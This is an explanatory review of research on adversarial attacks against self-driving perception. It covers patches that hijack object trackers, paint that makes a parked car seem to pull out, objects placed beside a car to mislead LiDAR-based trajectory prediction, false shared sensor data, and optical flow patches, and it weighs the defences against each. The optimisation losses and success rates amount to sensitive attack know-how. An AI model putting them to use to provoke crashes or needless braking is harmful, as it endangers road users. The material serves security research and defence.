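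In digital tests, Ma and colleagues combined four detectors with four trackers, using clips from two datasets. ControlLoc succeeded in 98.1% of cases, after an average of 2.8 attacked frames. The lowest success rate for any detector was 95.1%, for YOLOX, and the lowest for any tracker was 96.9%, for Apollo's. The team optimised the patches on the detectors alone, so the results show that one patch can work with several trackers. The attacker only needs to know one thing about a tracker, which is how much overlap it requires.

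In a direct comparison on Apollo's tracker, ControlLoc succeeded in 90% of tests on YOLOX and 99.4% on the other three detectors, while the 2020 method succeeded in 8.3% and 24.8%.

### Outdoor videos and simulated crashes

The attack needs one pattern to shift the box and another to hide the vehicle. A printed patch can't change between frames, so the researchers displayed the patterns on a screen at the back of a real car. They filmed the car from an approaching vehicle on roads at their institute, then ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the videos.

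They tested four sideways positions, three light levels and six backgrounds, with five videos of each combination. ControlLoc succeeded in 79% of the 360 videos, while the 2020 method never succeeded. Each cell in this table covers 60 videos:

| Light | Move-in attack | Move-out attack |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 78% | 75% |
| Cloudy | 98% | 75% |
| Night | 83% | 62% |

Sunlight made the patterns look dimmer, and the screen caused glare at night. Moving a vehicle's track out of the lane was harder, and this is the error that could make a car drive into that vehicle.

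To see how a car would react, Ma and colleagues ran Apollo in the LGSVL simulator, with other traffic and some rain and fog. They fed in false tracks with the speed, duration and position they had measured outdoors, rather than having the simulator process images of the patch. In the paper's detailed results, the car collided in 72.1% of move-out runs and made unnecessary emergency stops in 82.9% of move-in runs, and it did neither without an attack. The abstract gives 72.5% and 96.3%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

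The move-out attack caused more collisions at higher speeds. At 10 km/h, it often ended before the car reached the vehicle ahead, so the car had time to detect that vehicle again. The move-in attack worked less well at high speed, because the car could pass the parked vehicle before the false track had moved into the car's path.

The researchers did not test a complete car on the road. The outdoor videos show that a pattern can hijack a track, and the simulation shows what a hijacked track could do, but the pattern did not cause a car to brake or crash in any single test. The attack is also white-box. Ma and colleagues did not test commercial cars, and they cite the rooftop study of commercial sign recognition as evidence that academic attacks often have little effect on such cars.

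### Trackers without a Kalman filter

According to Ma and colleagues, 87% of the 15 best trackers with public code on a standard benchmark use the same rules for creating and deleting tracks. Some newer ones work differently, by carrying learned features of each object from image to image. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (2026) tested hijacking on two of these, MOTR and Samba, in crowded scenes with about 150 objects per image. Higher scores are better, on a scale from 0 to 100:

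| Score | MOTR, no attack | MOTR, hijacking | Samba, no attack | Samba, hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall tracking | 55.1 | 43.6 | 62.5 | 54.7 |
| Finding objects | 40.6 | 38.0 | 47.8 | 38.8 |
| Linking them over time | 75.9 | 51.6 | 83.3 | 79.0 |

Hijacking is meant to damage the links between images, and that was its main effect on MOTR. On Samba, it mostly made the tracker lose objects and did little to the links. An attack designed for this type of tracker lowered Samba's overall score further, to 46.9. Replacing the Kalman filter therefore changes how the attack works but doesn't make a tracker safe.

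### Checking whether motion fits the class

A car can also use its tracker's output to detect some attacks. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence called PercepGuard, which relies on different types of object moving differently. When one car follows another on a highway, the car ahead stays near the middle of the image and its box is wide. If an attack makes the detector label that car a person, the label no longer fits the movement.

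PercepGuard uses a *recurrent neural network*, which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a summary forward. Each item is a box $b_i$, described by its centre, height and width. The network updates its summary $g_i$ and predicts a class $c'$ from it:

$$g_i = F(b_i,\, g_{i-1}), \qquad c' = \arg\max\, C(g_i).$$

If $c'$ differs from the detector's class $c$, the software raises an alarm. It needs about five images, or 0.17 seconds at 30 images per second. Because it never examines the pixels, it can work against stickers, projectors and screens.

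On recorded drives, PercepGuard raised false alarms for 5% of objects. That is too many for a car to brake at each alarm, and Man and colleagues recommend sending the planner a warning rather than an instruction to ignore the object. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of misclassification attacks by attackers who did not know about it. The detection rate fell to 86% for the largest patches when attackers adapted by also trying to give the boxes a person's proportions.

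Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed raised PercepGuard's detection rate to 99% in simulated drives, because a person can't keep pace with a car at 30 mph. The rate fell to 73% if the attacker also falsified the speed sensor and the LiDAR. In tests with real vehicles, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. In the two it missed, the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian.

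### A correct class with a false motion

Tracker hijacking doesn't create the mismatch that PercepGuard looks for:

| Situation | Detector's class | Class that fits the motion | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector labels a car ahead as a person | Person | Car | Yes |
| The detector labels a screen on a moving truck as a stop sign | Stop sign | Vehicle | Yes |
| A hijacked track moves out of the lane | Car | Car | No |
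| A hijacked track moves into the lane | Car | Car | No |

In the worked example, the van's track moves sideways at 4 m/s while its forward speed stays the same. If the van is travelling at 20 m/s, this looks like a sharp lane change. The class is correct and the motion is typical of vans, but this van isn't changing lanes. To detect the error, the software would have to compare the track with evidence of the van's actual position.

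When Ma and colleagues tested PercepGuard, ControlLoc evaded it in 98.8% of cases. Man and colleagues had expected that PercepGuard might catch hijacking, because a patch fixed to a vehicle moves with it, so an attacker would struggle to keep a false movement consistent over many images. But the attacker controls only a few images. After that, the Kalman filter moves the track in a straight line at constant speed, which is smoother than the motion of most real detections.

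They had a similar result with PhySense, which Yu, Li and colleagues designed to detect and correct misclassification. PhySense also considers an object's appearance and its interactions with other objects, but ControlLoc still evaded it in 89% of cases. The patch barely changes the vehicle's appearance, and the false movement is plausible among other traffic.

VOGUES, a third consistency check, failed for a different reason. Its designers had evaluated it on trackers that follow a single object. When there were many objects, it often compared one object's data with another's and raised false alarms in 95% of normal cases. Ma and colleagues still consider consistency checks promising if researchers can reduce these mismatches.

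### Filters, LiDAR and the deletion rule

Ma and colleagues also tested five ways of cleaning up the image before detection. As with the patches against depth networks, only median blurring helped noticeably, and it worsened results on normal images.

LiDAR could be more useful, depending on how the car combined it with the camera. When Apollo's fusion system used the camera as its main sensor, the attack still succeeded in 76.8% of simulated runs. When LiDAR was the main sensor, it could often correct the error, which isn't possible in cars that rely on cameras.

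The researchers suggest stricter rules for tracks that no longer match any detection, such as lowering their confidence over time. In the worked example, the false track travels 8.3 m before the tracker deletes it if $R = 60$, and only 1.1 m if $R = 6$, which keeps it in the lane. But with $R = 6$ the tracker would also delete a real vehicle's track after six missed detections, and an attacker who only wants to hide a vehicle would need to fool the detector for 0.2 seconds instead of 2.

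Keeping unmatched tracks for a long time also lets an attacker flood the tracker with false boxes until it responds too slowly. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* reports a test in which such an attack raised the average number of stored tracks from about 20 to nearly 1,700, and the time for each tracking step from 3 to 140 milliseconds. According to *TrackShield*, the whole perception system commonly has only 33 to 100 milliseconds per image. *TrackShield* proposes limiting how many tracks the tracker stores and how much matching it does for each image.

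## A parked car painted to look as if it is pulling out

*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed paint pattern to get an effect similar to ControlLoc's, which needed a screen on the back of a car to change the pattern between frames. As an automated car drives past the painted parked car, its cameras record the paint from a new angle in each frame, so the pattern looks different each time. Ju and colleagues optimise the paint so that a 3D detector places the parked car further towards the automated car's path in each of three frames. The prediction software then forecasts that the parked car will cut in, and the planner brakes.

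### One texture, three views

Ju and colleagues want a different error from each angle, in a fixed order, whereas Lyu and colleagues wanted their texture to hide a car equally well from every side.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 36 km/h approaches a parked car 3.5 m to one side of its path. The parked car is 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. From 20 m behind, the camera views it at an angle of 10°, and its side makes up about 30% of its visible width. One second later, from 10 m behind, the angle is 19° and the side makes up 47%. Paint on the side therefore affects the later image more, which probably helps the optimisation produce a larger error in that image.

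Ju and colleagues kept only scenes in which the angle changed enough and the vehicle stayed visible, in front of the automated car, and close to its path without blocking it. The software then rendered the texture onto the vehicle's body, leaving out the windows, tyres and mirrors.

### Move, progress and fidelity

The attacker first chooses which false movement to aim for by trying a set of directions and step sizes and keeping the combination that disturbs the planner most. Averaging the results over the training scenes gives a direction $\bar u$ and a step $\bar s$ per frame. The attacker needs a planner for this search, but Ju and colleagues assume the attacker knows nothing about the one in the victim's car.

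If $c_k$ is the centre of the vehicle's detected box in frame $k$ with normal paint, and $\hat c_k$ is the centre with the camouflage, the displacement in the chosen direction is

$$d_k = (\hat c_k - c_k)^{\top}\,\bar u.$$

The optimisation then minimises three main losses:

$$L_{\text{move}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} d_k, \qquad L_{\text{progress}} = \sum_{k=1}^{2} (d_{k+1}-d_k-\bar s)^2, \qquad L_{\text{fidelity}} = \|\hat r - r\|.$$

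The move loss falls as the total displacement grows. On its own, it would accept a box that jumps to one side and stays there, which creates no lasting false speed. The progress loss penalises this by comparing the increase between frames with the intended step. For an invented step of 0.26 m, the two losses rate a jump and a steady drift as follows:

| Displacement in frames 1, 2 and 3 | Move loss | Progress loss |
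|---|---|---|
| 0.42 m, 0.42 m, 0.42 m | −1.26 | 0.135 |
| 0.18 m, 0.37 m, 0.70 m | −1.25 | 0.010 |

The fidelity loss compares the box's confidence, length, width, height and heading under normal paint ($r$) with the same properties under the camouflage ($\hat r$). It keeps the vehicle detected and stops the box from changing shape, so the tracker still receives an ordinary vehicle box in slightly the wrong place. A further term keeps the colours smooth and printable.

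### How often the planner braked

Ju and colleagues used 220 scenes from nuScenes, grouped by type of vehicle (SUV, sedan or van), by whether it was ahead on the left or right, and by whether it faced the same way as the automated car or the opposite way. They attacked three BEV detectors and passed the resulting boxes to two pipelines, A and B, each with its own tracker, predictor and planner. An attack counted as successful if the planner braked at 3 m/s² or more during the three frames.

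The two largest groups, SUVs and sedans ahead on the right and facing the same way, contain 120 of the scenes. In each group, the researchers optimised one texture on four fifths of the scenes and tested it on the rest, rotating until they had tested every scene:

| Vehicle and detector | Displacement in frames 1, 2 and 3 | Displacement grew in every frame | Hard braking, pipeline A | Hard braking, pipeline B |
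|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUV, BEVDet | 0.18, 0.37, 0.70 m | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.3% |
| SUV, BEVDepth | 0.13, 0.27, 0.46 m | 66.7% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SUV, FastBEV++ | 0.11, 0.30, 0.45 m | 70.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Sedan, BEVDet | 0.14, 0.33, 0.65 m | 75.0% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Sedan, BEVDepth | 0.07, 0.17, 0.39 m | 61.7% | 48.3% | 61.7% |
| Sedan, FastBEV++ | 0.10, 0.28, 0.48 m | 73.0% | 61.7% | 63.3% |
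| Average | 0.12, 0.29, 0.52 m | 70.8% | 55.3% | 62.2% |

A larger displacement didn't reliably cause more braking. The largest, 0.70 m, led to hard braking in 50.0% of scenes on pipeline A, a smaller share than displacements of 0.45 m and 0.46 m did.

The 87.5% success rate in the abstract comes from a group of eight vans, where the attack succeeded seven times. Ten groups had too few scenes to split into training and test sets, so Ju and colleagues optimised and tested the textures on the same scenes. Across these ten groups, the attack succeeded in 75 of 100 scenes. These results show what an attacker might achieve after preparing for a particular situation. The averages of 55.3% and 62.2% better indicate how often the attack would succeed in a new scene. Even those rates required varied training data, since results on new scenes became stable only with about 35 to 40 training scenes.

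The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using BEVDet:

| Version | Final displacement | Hard braking, pipeline A | Hard braking, pipeline B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.68 m | 57.5% | 65.0% |
| Without choosing scenes by viewing angle | 0.48 m | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| Without the move loss | 0.12 m | 15.8% | 23.3% |
| Without the progress loss | 0.51 m | 26.7% | 41.7% |
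| Without the fidelity loss | 0.64 m | 49.2% | 57.5% |

Without the progress loss, the box still moved by half a metre, but hard braking on pipeline A fell by more than half. This is good evidence that the planner responds more to a steady drift than to the size of the error.

The version without the move loss also works as a rough control because it barely moved the box. The planners still braked hard with it in 16% to 23% of scenes. The results don't include a braking rate for the same vehicles in normal paint, so the camouflage may not have caused all the braking counted as a success.

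### From displacement to sideways speed

The vehicle's apparent speed depends on the time between frames, which Ju and colleagues don't state. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, explain that the dataset's cameras record 12 images per second, but that annotators marked the objects in only two frames per second. Applied to the displacements of 0.18, 0.37 and 0.70 m, these two rates give very different speeds:

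| Time between frames | Speed from frame 1 to 2 | Speed from frame 2 to 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (annotated frames) | 0.38 m/s | 0.66 m/s | 0.52 m/s |
| 0.083 s (every camera image) | 2.3 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 3.1 m/s |

The half-second interval is more likely because Ju and colleagues used the annotations to place the texture on each vehicle and needed the viewing angle to change noticeably over three frames. In the parked-car example, the angle changes by 9° in the last second before the 10 m mark but by less than 3° in the last sixth of a second.

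At 0.52 m/s, the vehicle appears to drift slowly towards the automated car's path. This is close to the speed of a gentle lane change, since moving over by 3.5 m in five seconds averages 0.7 m/s. The movement also appears to speed up. Three seconds later, the vehicle would be 2.7 m out of place if it kept its last speed, or 5.6 m if each step continued to grow by 0.14 m, as it did between the first and the second. The predicted paths in the experiments were wrong by about 3 m on average.

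These figures treat the whole displacement as sideways, but the planner search may have chosen a direction that is partly forwards or backwards.

### Normal wandering and comfortable braking

European approval rules for automated lane-keeping help show how unusual these displacements are. The rules include two computer models of a competent and careful driver, which Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. One model treats a vehicle in the next lane as wandering normally while it stays within 0.375 m of the lane's centre. For a vehicle that starts in the centre, displacements of 0.18 m and 0.37 m would count as normal, and only the third, 0.70 m, as the start of a cut-in. The model then waits another 1.15 seconds and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away, so it would not have braked within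 the three frames.

However, when Olleja and colleagues applied this model to 38 real near-crashes in which a vehicle cut in, it waited too long to brake in three of them and crashed. The other model usually braked much earlier than the human drivers had, and may be too sensitive to sideways movement. Making a planner ignore small drifts would therefore weaken the camouflage but also delay the response to real cut-ins.

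The second model also treats braking of up to 4 m/s² as comfortable. Ju and colleagues set the threshold for hard braking at 3 m/s², and the strongest braking averaged 3.43 m/s² on pipeline A and 4.45 m/s² on pipeline B, so some of their successes would feel like ordinary slowing to a passenger. Unnecessary slowing can still help an attacker who wants to keep the automated car behind. In one scene, the automated car was planning to overtake a vehicle preparing to turn right. Under attack, the vehicle's box drifted left by up to 1.16 m, and the planner cancelled the manoeuvre.

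### A texture that works on one detector

The attack is white-box, and it hardly transferred to other detectors. When the researchers tested a texture on a detector they hadn't used to optimise it, the final displacement was at most 0.13 m, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 m on the original detector. In one case the box moved slightly the wrong way. Lyu and colleagues' texture transferred much better, probably because hiding a car only requires weakening the evidence for it, while moving its box requires an error in a particular direction, and each detector calculates positions differently. The attack transferred better between types of vehicle. Textures made for SUVs and sedans still moved the box by about 0.35 m when the researchers swapped them.

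All of these results come from textures rendered into recorded images, so no car was physically painted and the recorded drives couldn't change when the planner braked. Ju and colleagues describe a parked car as a possible use, but they label vehicles by direction and don't report separate results for parked ones. When they optimised textures for individual scenes, the attack was stronger at lower relative speeds. The relative speed between an automated car and a parked car is the automated car's full speed, so a parked car may be harder to use than one in slow traffic.

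They suggest sensor fusion and physical consistency checks as defences but don't test them. A parked car would be a good case for a consistency check, because a car can't slide sideways without rolling forwards or backwards. The fidelity loss keeps the box's heading nearly constant, so a parked car's false movement could look like such a slide. A car travelling at 10 m/s would be harder to check, since it needs to turn by only 3° to move sideways at 0.52 m/s.

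### Objects beside a parked car

Paint doesn't move LiDAR points, but an attacker can add new ones by placing objects near a parked car. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the Lou who led the R-PGA study) used ordinary objects, such as pieces of cardboard. The detector treats some of the extra points as part of the car, and shifts or turns the car's bounding box.

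In tests on 100 nuScenes scenes, the position errors were mostly within 1 m, but the estimated heading was sometimes nearly reversed. Most random placements are harmless, because the predicted path leads away from the automated car. Searching for a harmful placement directly is slow, and a placement that works at one speed may fail at another.

Lou and colleagues simplified the search by finding which frame most affects the prediction. The predictors they tested use an object's last five recorded states. Without an attack, the parked car's predicted path was on average 6.3 m from the automated car's planned path. Disturbing only the newest state cut this distance to 2.7 m for the predictor Trajectron++ and 3.9 m for AgentFormer, while disturbing only the oldest state cut it to 5.9 m for AgentFormer. Trajectron++ relies heavily on the latest state, and AgentFormer measures all positions relative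 to it.

The attacker can therefore concentrate on a single spot on the road. The LiDAR scan from that spot is the same at any speed, although the earlier scans differ. The method works backwards, first looking for a box error $\delta$ that brings the two paths together over a range of speeds $v$:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_{v}\,\big\|\tilde Y^{v} - P^{v}\big\|_2.$$

Here $\tilde Y^{v}$ is the predicted path of the parked car and $P^{v}$ is the planned path of the automated car. The second stage looks for object positions that produce this box error.

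The predicted path crossed the planned one in up to 63% of cases. This "collision rate" does not measure actual crashes. In a test with a smaller search, the attack caused sudden braking, acceleration or a lane change in more than half of 400 planned paths.

Unlike the camouflage, this attack has also been tested physically. The researchers drove a car with a LiDAR past a parked Tesla at 5 or 10 km/h and ran the driving software on the recorded data. The planned path changed by more than 1 m on average in 18 of 20 trials, compared with none of the 10 trials with objects in random places. When the car drove 1 m to the left or right of the expected line, the attack succeeded in only 5 of 10 trials.

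The effect also fades quickly, because the false state is no longer the newest one once the car has passed the chosen spot. The car may then resume normal driving. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, addressed this by choosing object positions that disturb several frames in a row. In 50 nuScenes scenes, the paths crossed in 64% of cases at the chosen spot, compared with 42% for the earlier method. Averaged over four time steps, the rates were 53% and 26%. On a different predictor, the newer method had no such advantage, with rates of 26% and 28%. They tested it only on recorded data.

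The reversed headings suggest a defence. A car with wheelbase $L_w$, speed $v$ and maximum steering angle $\theta_{\max}$ can turn by at most

$$\Delta h_{\max} = \frac{v\,\Delta t\,\tan\theta_{\max}}{L_w}$$

in a time $\Delta t$, so a parked car can't turn at all. Lou and colleagues flagged any scene in which the heading changed faster than this at least twice, and replaced the suspicious states with plausible ones. The check caught 178 of 400 attacks and lowered the collision rate from 40% to 25%. PercepGuard caught only 4 of the 400, because the box still belongs to an ordinary car. The heading check would probably miss the camouflage, whose fidelity loss keeps the heading steady.

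### False data from a cooperating vehicle

Some research systems use *collaborative perception*, in which vehicles share sensor data by radio so that each can detect objects hidden from its own sensors. The vehicles usually share features, the intermediate results of a neural network, and the receiving car merges them with its own before detecting objects. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) shows how one participant that sends false data can give another vehicle a false trajectory. Qingzhao Zhang, the lead author, also worked on the camouflage paper.

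The attacker's vehicle calculates the features it would have sent if the target vehicle were slightly to one side, and strengthens them to outweigh the correct data from the other vehicles. Checking the sender's identity doesn't help, because the attacker is a legitimate member of the group. The false position stays within 0.5 m of the true one in each of three frames. At 10 frames per second, an even drift from zero to 0.5 m over three frames looks like motion at 1.7 m/s, which would move the vehicle 3.3 m in a two-second prediction. Zhang and colleagues measured typical prediction errors of about 3 to 5 m.

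They first tested the attack on recorded traffic and counted how often the target's predicted path came within 3 m of the victim. When the attacker had full knowledge of the victim's perception model and predictor, the path came that close in 25% to 46% of simulated scenes, depending on the model, but in only 11% of scenes recorded on real roads.

They then ran the attack in CARLA, with a car that reacted to what it detected. Making a vehicle in the next lane appear to be in the car's lane caused needless braking in 9 of 12 runs, and the car lost about half its speed within a second on average. The attack can also hide a real danger, which neither the camouflage nor the objects beside a parked car were designed to do. When the attacker made a stopped vehicle in the car's lane appear to be outside it, the car braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In the worst case, it was still travelling at 22 km/h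 with 0.1 seconds left before impact.

Existing defences look for large changes, such as an object that one vehicle reports and another doesn't. They caught at most 13% of the attacks in recorded traffic. The researchers' defence, PoseGuard, compares the shared features only around objects that could affect the car's path, so the rest of the map doesn't dilute a small change. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 58% to 84% of attacks in simulated scenes and about half in real ones. PoseGuard mainly detects the strengthened features, so an attacker who sends them at normal strength is much harder to catch. But the attack then moves the box less reliably. In single-frame tests, its success rate fell from 75–94% to 42–68%.

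## Patches that corrupt optical flow

Attacks on tracking and trajectory prediction falsify motion by shifting an object's box. A car can also estimate motion without boxes, by calculating how far each pixel has moved between two consecutive images. This estimate, called *optical flow*, covers the whole image, so it can reveal a moving object that the detector doesn't recognise. In one early optical flow network, however, a patch covering about 0.5% of the image could corrupt the flow across half the image.

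### Motion for every pixel

Optical flow gives each pixel a horizontal shift $u$ and a vertical shift $v$. Classical methods assume *brightness constancy*, meaning that a point keeps the same brightness $I$ as it moves:

$$I(x,\,y,\,t) \approx I(x+u,\;y+v,\;t+1).$$

For small movements this becomes

$$I_x u + I_y v + I_t = 0,$$

where $I_x$ and $I_y$ measure how quickly the brightness changes across the image, and $I_t$ measures how quickly it changes over time at a fixed pixel. A single pixel provides one equation for two unknowns. On a vertical stripe, for example, $I_y$ is zero, so the equation contains no information about movement up or down. This is the *aperture problem*. Looking at a larger area usually solves it, because the area contains edges in other directions.

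Much of the flow in a driving scene comes from the car's own movement. Suppose a camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and records 10 images per second from a car travelling at 15 m/s. A post 20 m ahead and 3 m to the side appears 105 pixels from the centre of the image. In the next image it is 18.5 m ahead and appears at 113.5 pixels, so its flow is 8.5 pixels outwards. A pedestrian in the same place who is walking towards the road at 1.5 m/s has a flow of 2.8 pixels outwards. The 5.7-pixel difference shows that the pedestrian is moving, and an error of that size in the estimated flow could hide the movement.

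*Physically Real-time Infrared Attack against Optical Flow Estimation Networks* (You, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists vehicle tracking and obstacle avoidance among the uses of optical flow, and cites a 2020 method that uses flow to steer a vehicle around obstacles.

### How a network compares two images

FlowNetC, from 2015, is an *encoder-decoder* network. Its encoder condenses both images into coarse features, and its decoder expands the result into a flow for every pixel. Between them, a *correlation layer* compares each feature $F_1$ in the first image with the features $F_2$ at nearby positions in the second:

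$$c(x,d) = F_1(x) \cdot F_2(x+d).$$

A high correlation value suggests that the point at $x$ has moved by $d$. This resembles stereo matching, except that the search runs in two dimensions instead of along a row. A related network, FlowNetS, has no correlation layer.

*Spatial pyramid* networks, such as SpyNet and PWC-Net, first estimate the flow on low-resolution copies of the images, then refine it on higher-resolution copies. RAFT (2020) compares every position in one image with every position in the other, then repeatedly corrects its estimate.

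### A patch that reverses the flow

Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Optical Flow*, introduced the first patch attack on these networks. They pasted a circular patch into the same place in both images, as if it were stuck to the windscreen, so the patch's true flow was zero. The optimisation minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\;\frac{(u,v)\cdot(\tilde u,\tilde v)}{\|(u,v)\|\;\|(\tilde u,\tilde v)\|},$$

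where $(u,v)$ is the network's flow without the patch and $(\tilde u,\tilde v)$ is its flow with the patch. This is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if the patch reverses the flow. Because the network's own clean output served as the reference, the researchers could optimise on about 32,000 unlabelled images instead of the 200 with measured flow.

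They tested the patches on KITTI images of 1280 × 384 pixels. The table gives the *endpoint error*, which is the average distance in pixels between the estimated and true flow:

| Network | Type | No patch | Patch of 0.1% of the image | 0.5% | 2.1% | 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | Encoder-decoder | 14.6 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 82.4 | 95.3 |
| FlowNet2 | Encoder-decoder | 11.9 | 17.0 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 59.6 |
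| SpyNet | Spatial pyramid | 20.3 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| PWC-Net | Spatial pyramid | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Back2Future | Spatial pyramid | 17.5 | 18.0 | 18.2 | 18.7 | 18.4 |

In the encoder-decoder networks, most of the added error was outside the patch. Ranjan and colleagues also optimised one patch on FlowNet2 and PWC-Net together and tested it on other methods. It raised FlowNetC's error to 86.1 pixels, or 80.7 excluding the area under the patch. It had no effect on PWC-Net, even though they had optimised it on that network. The errors of two classical methods, LDOF and EpicFlow, rose by at most 3%.

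The researchers then printed this patch and filmed it. FlowNetC's flow estimates were badly wrong whether or not the camera moved, but recovered when a person stood in front of the patch. The paper shows example images from this test but gives no error measurements, and the test did not involve a car.

Ranjan and colleagues attributed the weakness to the encoder-decoder design. They gave the networks two identical images of random noise with the patch added, so the correct flow was zero everywhere. In FlowNetC, the patch's influence spread across the whole image in the encoder and grew stronger in the decoder.

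### Why stripes confuse a small window

Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021), in *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, found a different cause. They also found that the 2019 experiments had scaled the input to FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from the networks' training images. With a patch covering 2.1% of the image in the worst position, correcting the scaling reduced FlowNetC's error from 94.5 to 52.7 pixels and FlowNet2's from 27.6 to 12.4, not far above FlowNet2's error of 10.1 without a patch. This left FlowNetC as the only network with a severe weakness to these patches.

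FlowNetS is also an encoder-decoder, but the same kind of patch raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels, which is evidence against the earlier explanation. To locate the fault in FlowNetC, Schrodi and colleagues ran the network on an attacked image and replaced the output of one part with what that part produced for a harmless noise patch. Replacing the correlation layer's output cut the error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels, while replacing the features that bypass that layer didn't reduce it.

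The patches contained repeating patterns, which cause false matches in FlowNetC as they do in stereo cameras. FlowNetC's correlation layer compares features that each cover a window of only 31 × 31 pixels, so many windows inside a striped patch about 100 pixels wide contain only stripes. Later layers then spread these errors into the surrounding area. The corresponding windows are 106 pixels wide in RAFT and 631 in PWC-Net, so they usually include some of the scene around the patch, which is easier to match.

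If this explanation is right, an attacker doesn't need to optimise anything. Schrodi and colleagues drew a circle of black and white stripes by hand and tried it at positions all over the image. These are the endpoint errors for a 2.1% patch:

| Network | No patch | Striped patch, median position | Striped patch, worst position |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 11.5 | 23.4 | 46.1 |
| FlowNetS | 14.3 | 14.6 | 20.1 |
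| FlowNet2 | 10.1 | 12.1 | 21.6 |
| PWC-Net | 12.6 | 12.0 | 16.9 |
| RAFT | 5.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 10.0 | 9.6 | 13.1 |

The stripes did nearly as much damage to FlowNetC as the optimised patch, and more to FlowNet2. Thicker stripes, which repeat fewer times within the circle, were less effective. The median errors for PWC-Net and RAFT were slightly lower than with no patch, probably because these networks correctly estimate the zero flow under the patch. Every network still did worse with the patch in its worst position, but Schrodi and colleagues consider this hard to exploit because that position varies between images.

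Robust FlowNetC, a repaired version of FlowNetC, has more layers before the correlation layer, which widens the window from 31 to 103 pixels, and it uses RAFT's training procedure. The new training may account for some of the improvement, but when the researchers compared versions with different window sizes, wider windows generally reduced the worst-case error.

They also tried to make RAFT vulnerable by giving it FlowNetC's encoder, but this raised its worst-case error only from 8.7 to 10.5 pixels. When they also removed RAFT's *context encoder*, which separately extracts features from the first image, the error rose to 19.1 pixels. A small window therefore contributes to the weakness, but other parts of a network can compensate for it.

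### Changes to the whole image

A wider window doesn't protect against an attacker who can edit every pixel. Schrodi and colleagues optimised faint changes, at most 2% of the brightness range per pixel, to make a network output a flow field of their choice. They could make it output the flow from a different street scene, or a field shaped like the number 42. The attack is white-box and also needs the exact images, which in practice means access to the car's camera data.

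A single faint pattern meant to work on any image had no severe effect. Schrodi and colleagues conclude that optical flow networks are safe as long as the attacker can't access the image stream. That conclusion is too broad because they didn't test other physical attacks, such as changing the light on an object.

Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn (2022), in *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow*, developed a stronger whole-image attack and used it to rank flow methods by robustness as well as accuracy. Schmalfuss and colleagues (2023), in *Distracting Downpour*, cautioned that such attacks ignore the scene's three-dimensional geometry and may reveal little about robustness on a real road. They instead optimised simulated snow, rain, fog and sparks that move correctly as the camera moves.

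### Removing the patch before estimating flow

Another possible defence is to find the patch and remove it from the image. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) tested two such methods, LGS and ILP, on seven networks. Both methods search for small blocks with unusually sharp changes in brightness, which are typical of adversarial patches. LGS then darkens the suspicious pixels, while ILP fills them in with colours from their surroundings.

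The researchers also built attacks that account for the defence. These add a penalty for sharp changes within the patch $P$, so that the optimisation favours smoother patterns that the defence may not notice:

$$L = L_{\text{flow}} + \alpha\,\|\nabla P\|.$$

This is the version for LGS, and the ILP version uses second derivatives. The defences also contain steps, such as cut-offs, that prevent the computer from calculating useful corrections to the patch, so the attack replaces those steps with approximations during optimisation.

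The table gives results for ILP, in pixels. The last three columns measure how much the patch changes the flow outside its own area:

| Network | Error on clean images, no defence | Error on clean images, ILP | Change from patch, no defence | Change from patch, ILP | Change from ILP-aware patch, ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 15.42 | 16.46 | 73.74 | 4.66 | 55.26 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 11.10 | 12.77 | 1.78 | 3.11 | 3.25 |
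| PWC-Net | 13.26 | 14.52 | 2.17 | 3.29 | 4.25 |
| RAFT | 0.63 | 1.36 | 0.33 | 1.43 | 1.49 |
| FlowFormer | 0.62 | 1.30 | 0.57 | 1.41 | 1.81 |

ILP greatly helped FlowNetC against an ordinary patch, but an attacker who knew about the defence undid most of the benefit. LGS was more robust, with a change of 23.4 pixels under the attack designed for it. For the other six networks, both defences made the results worse with or without an attack, and RAFT's error on clean images more than doubled.

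The damage occurs because ordinary scenes also contain sharp edges, and the defences remove some of them. This also makes the last two columns harder to interpret. The defences measure sharpness relative to the rest of the image, so a high-contrast patch can cause them to filter the patch and leave more of the real scene intact. The flow then partly recovers, but the measure counts any change as harm. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed this with a plain checkerboard, which changed RAFT's flow by 0.19 pixels without a defence and by 1.53 with ILP. The higher figures for RAFT therefore don't mean that the patch made its flow less accurate.

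### Changing the light on an object

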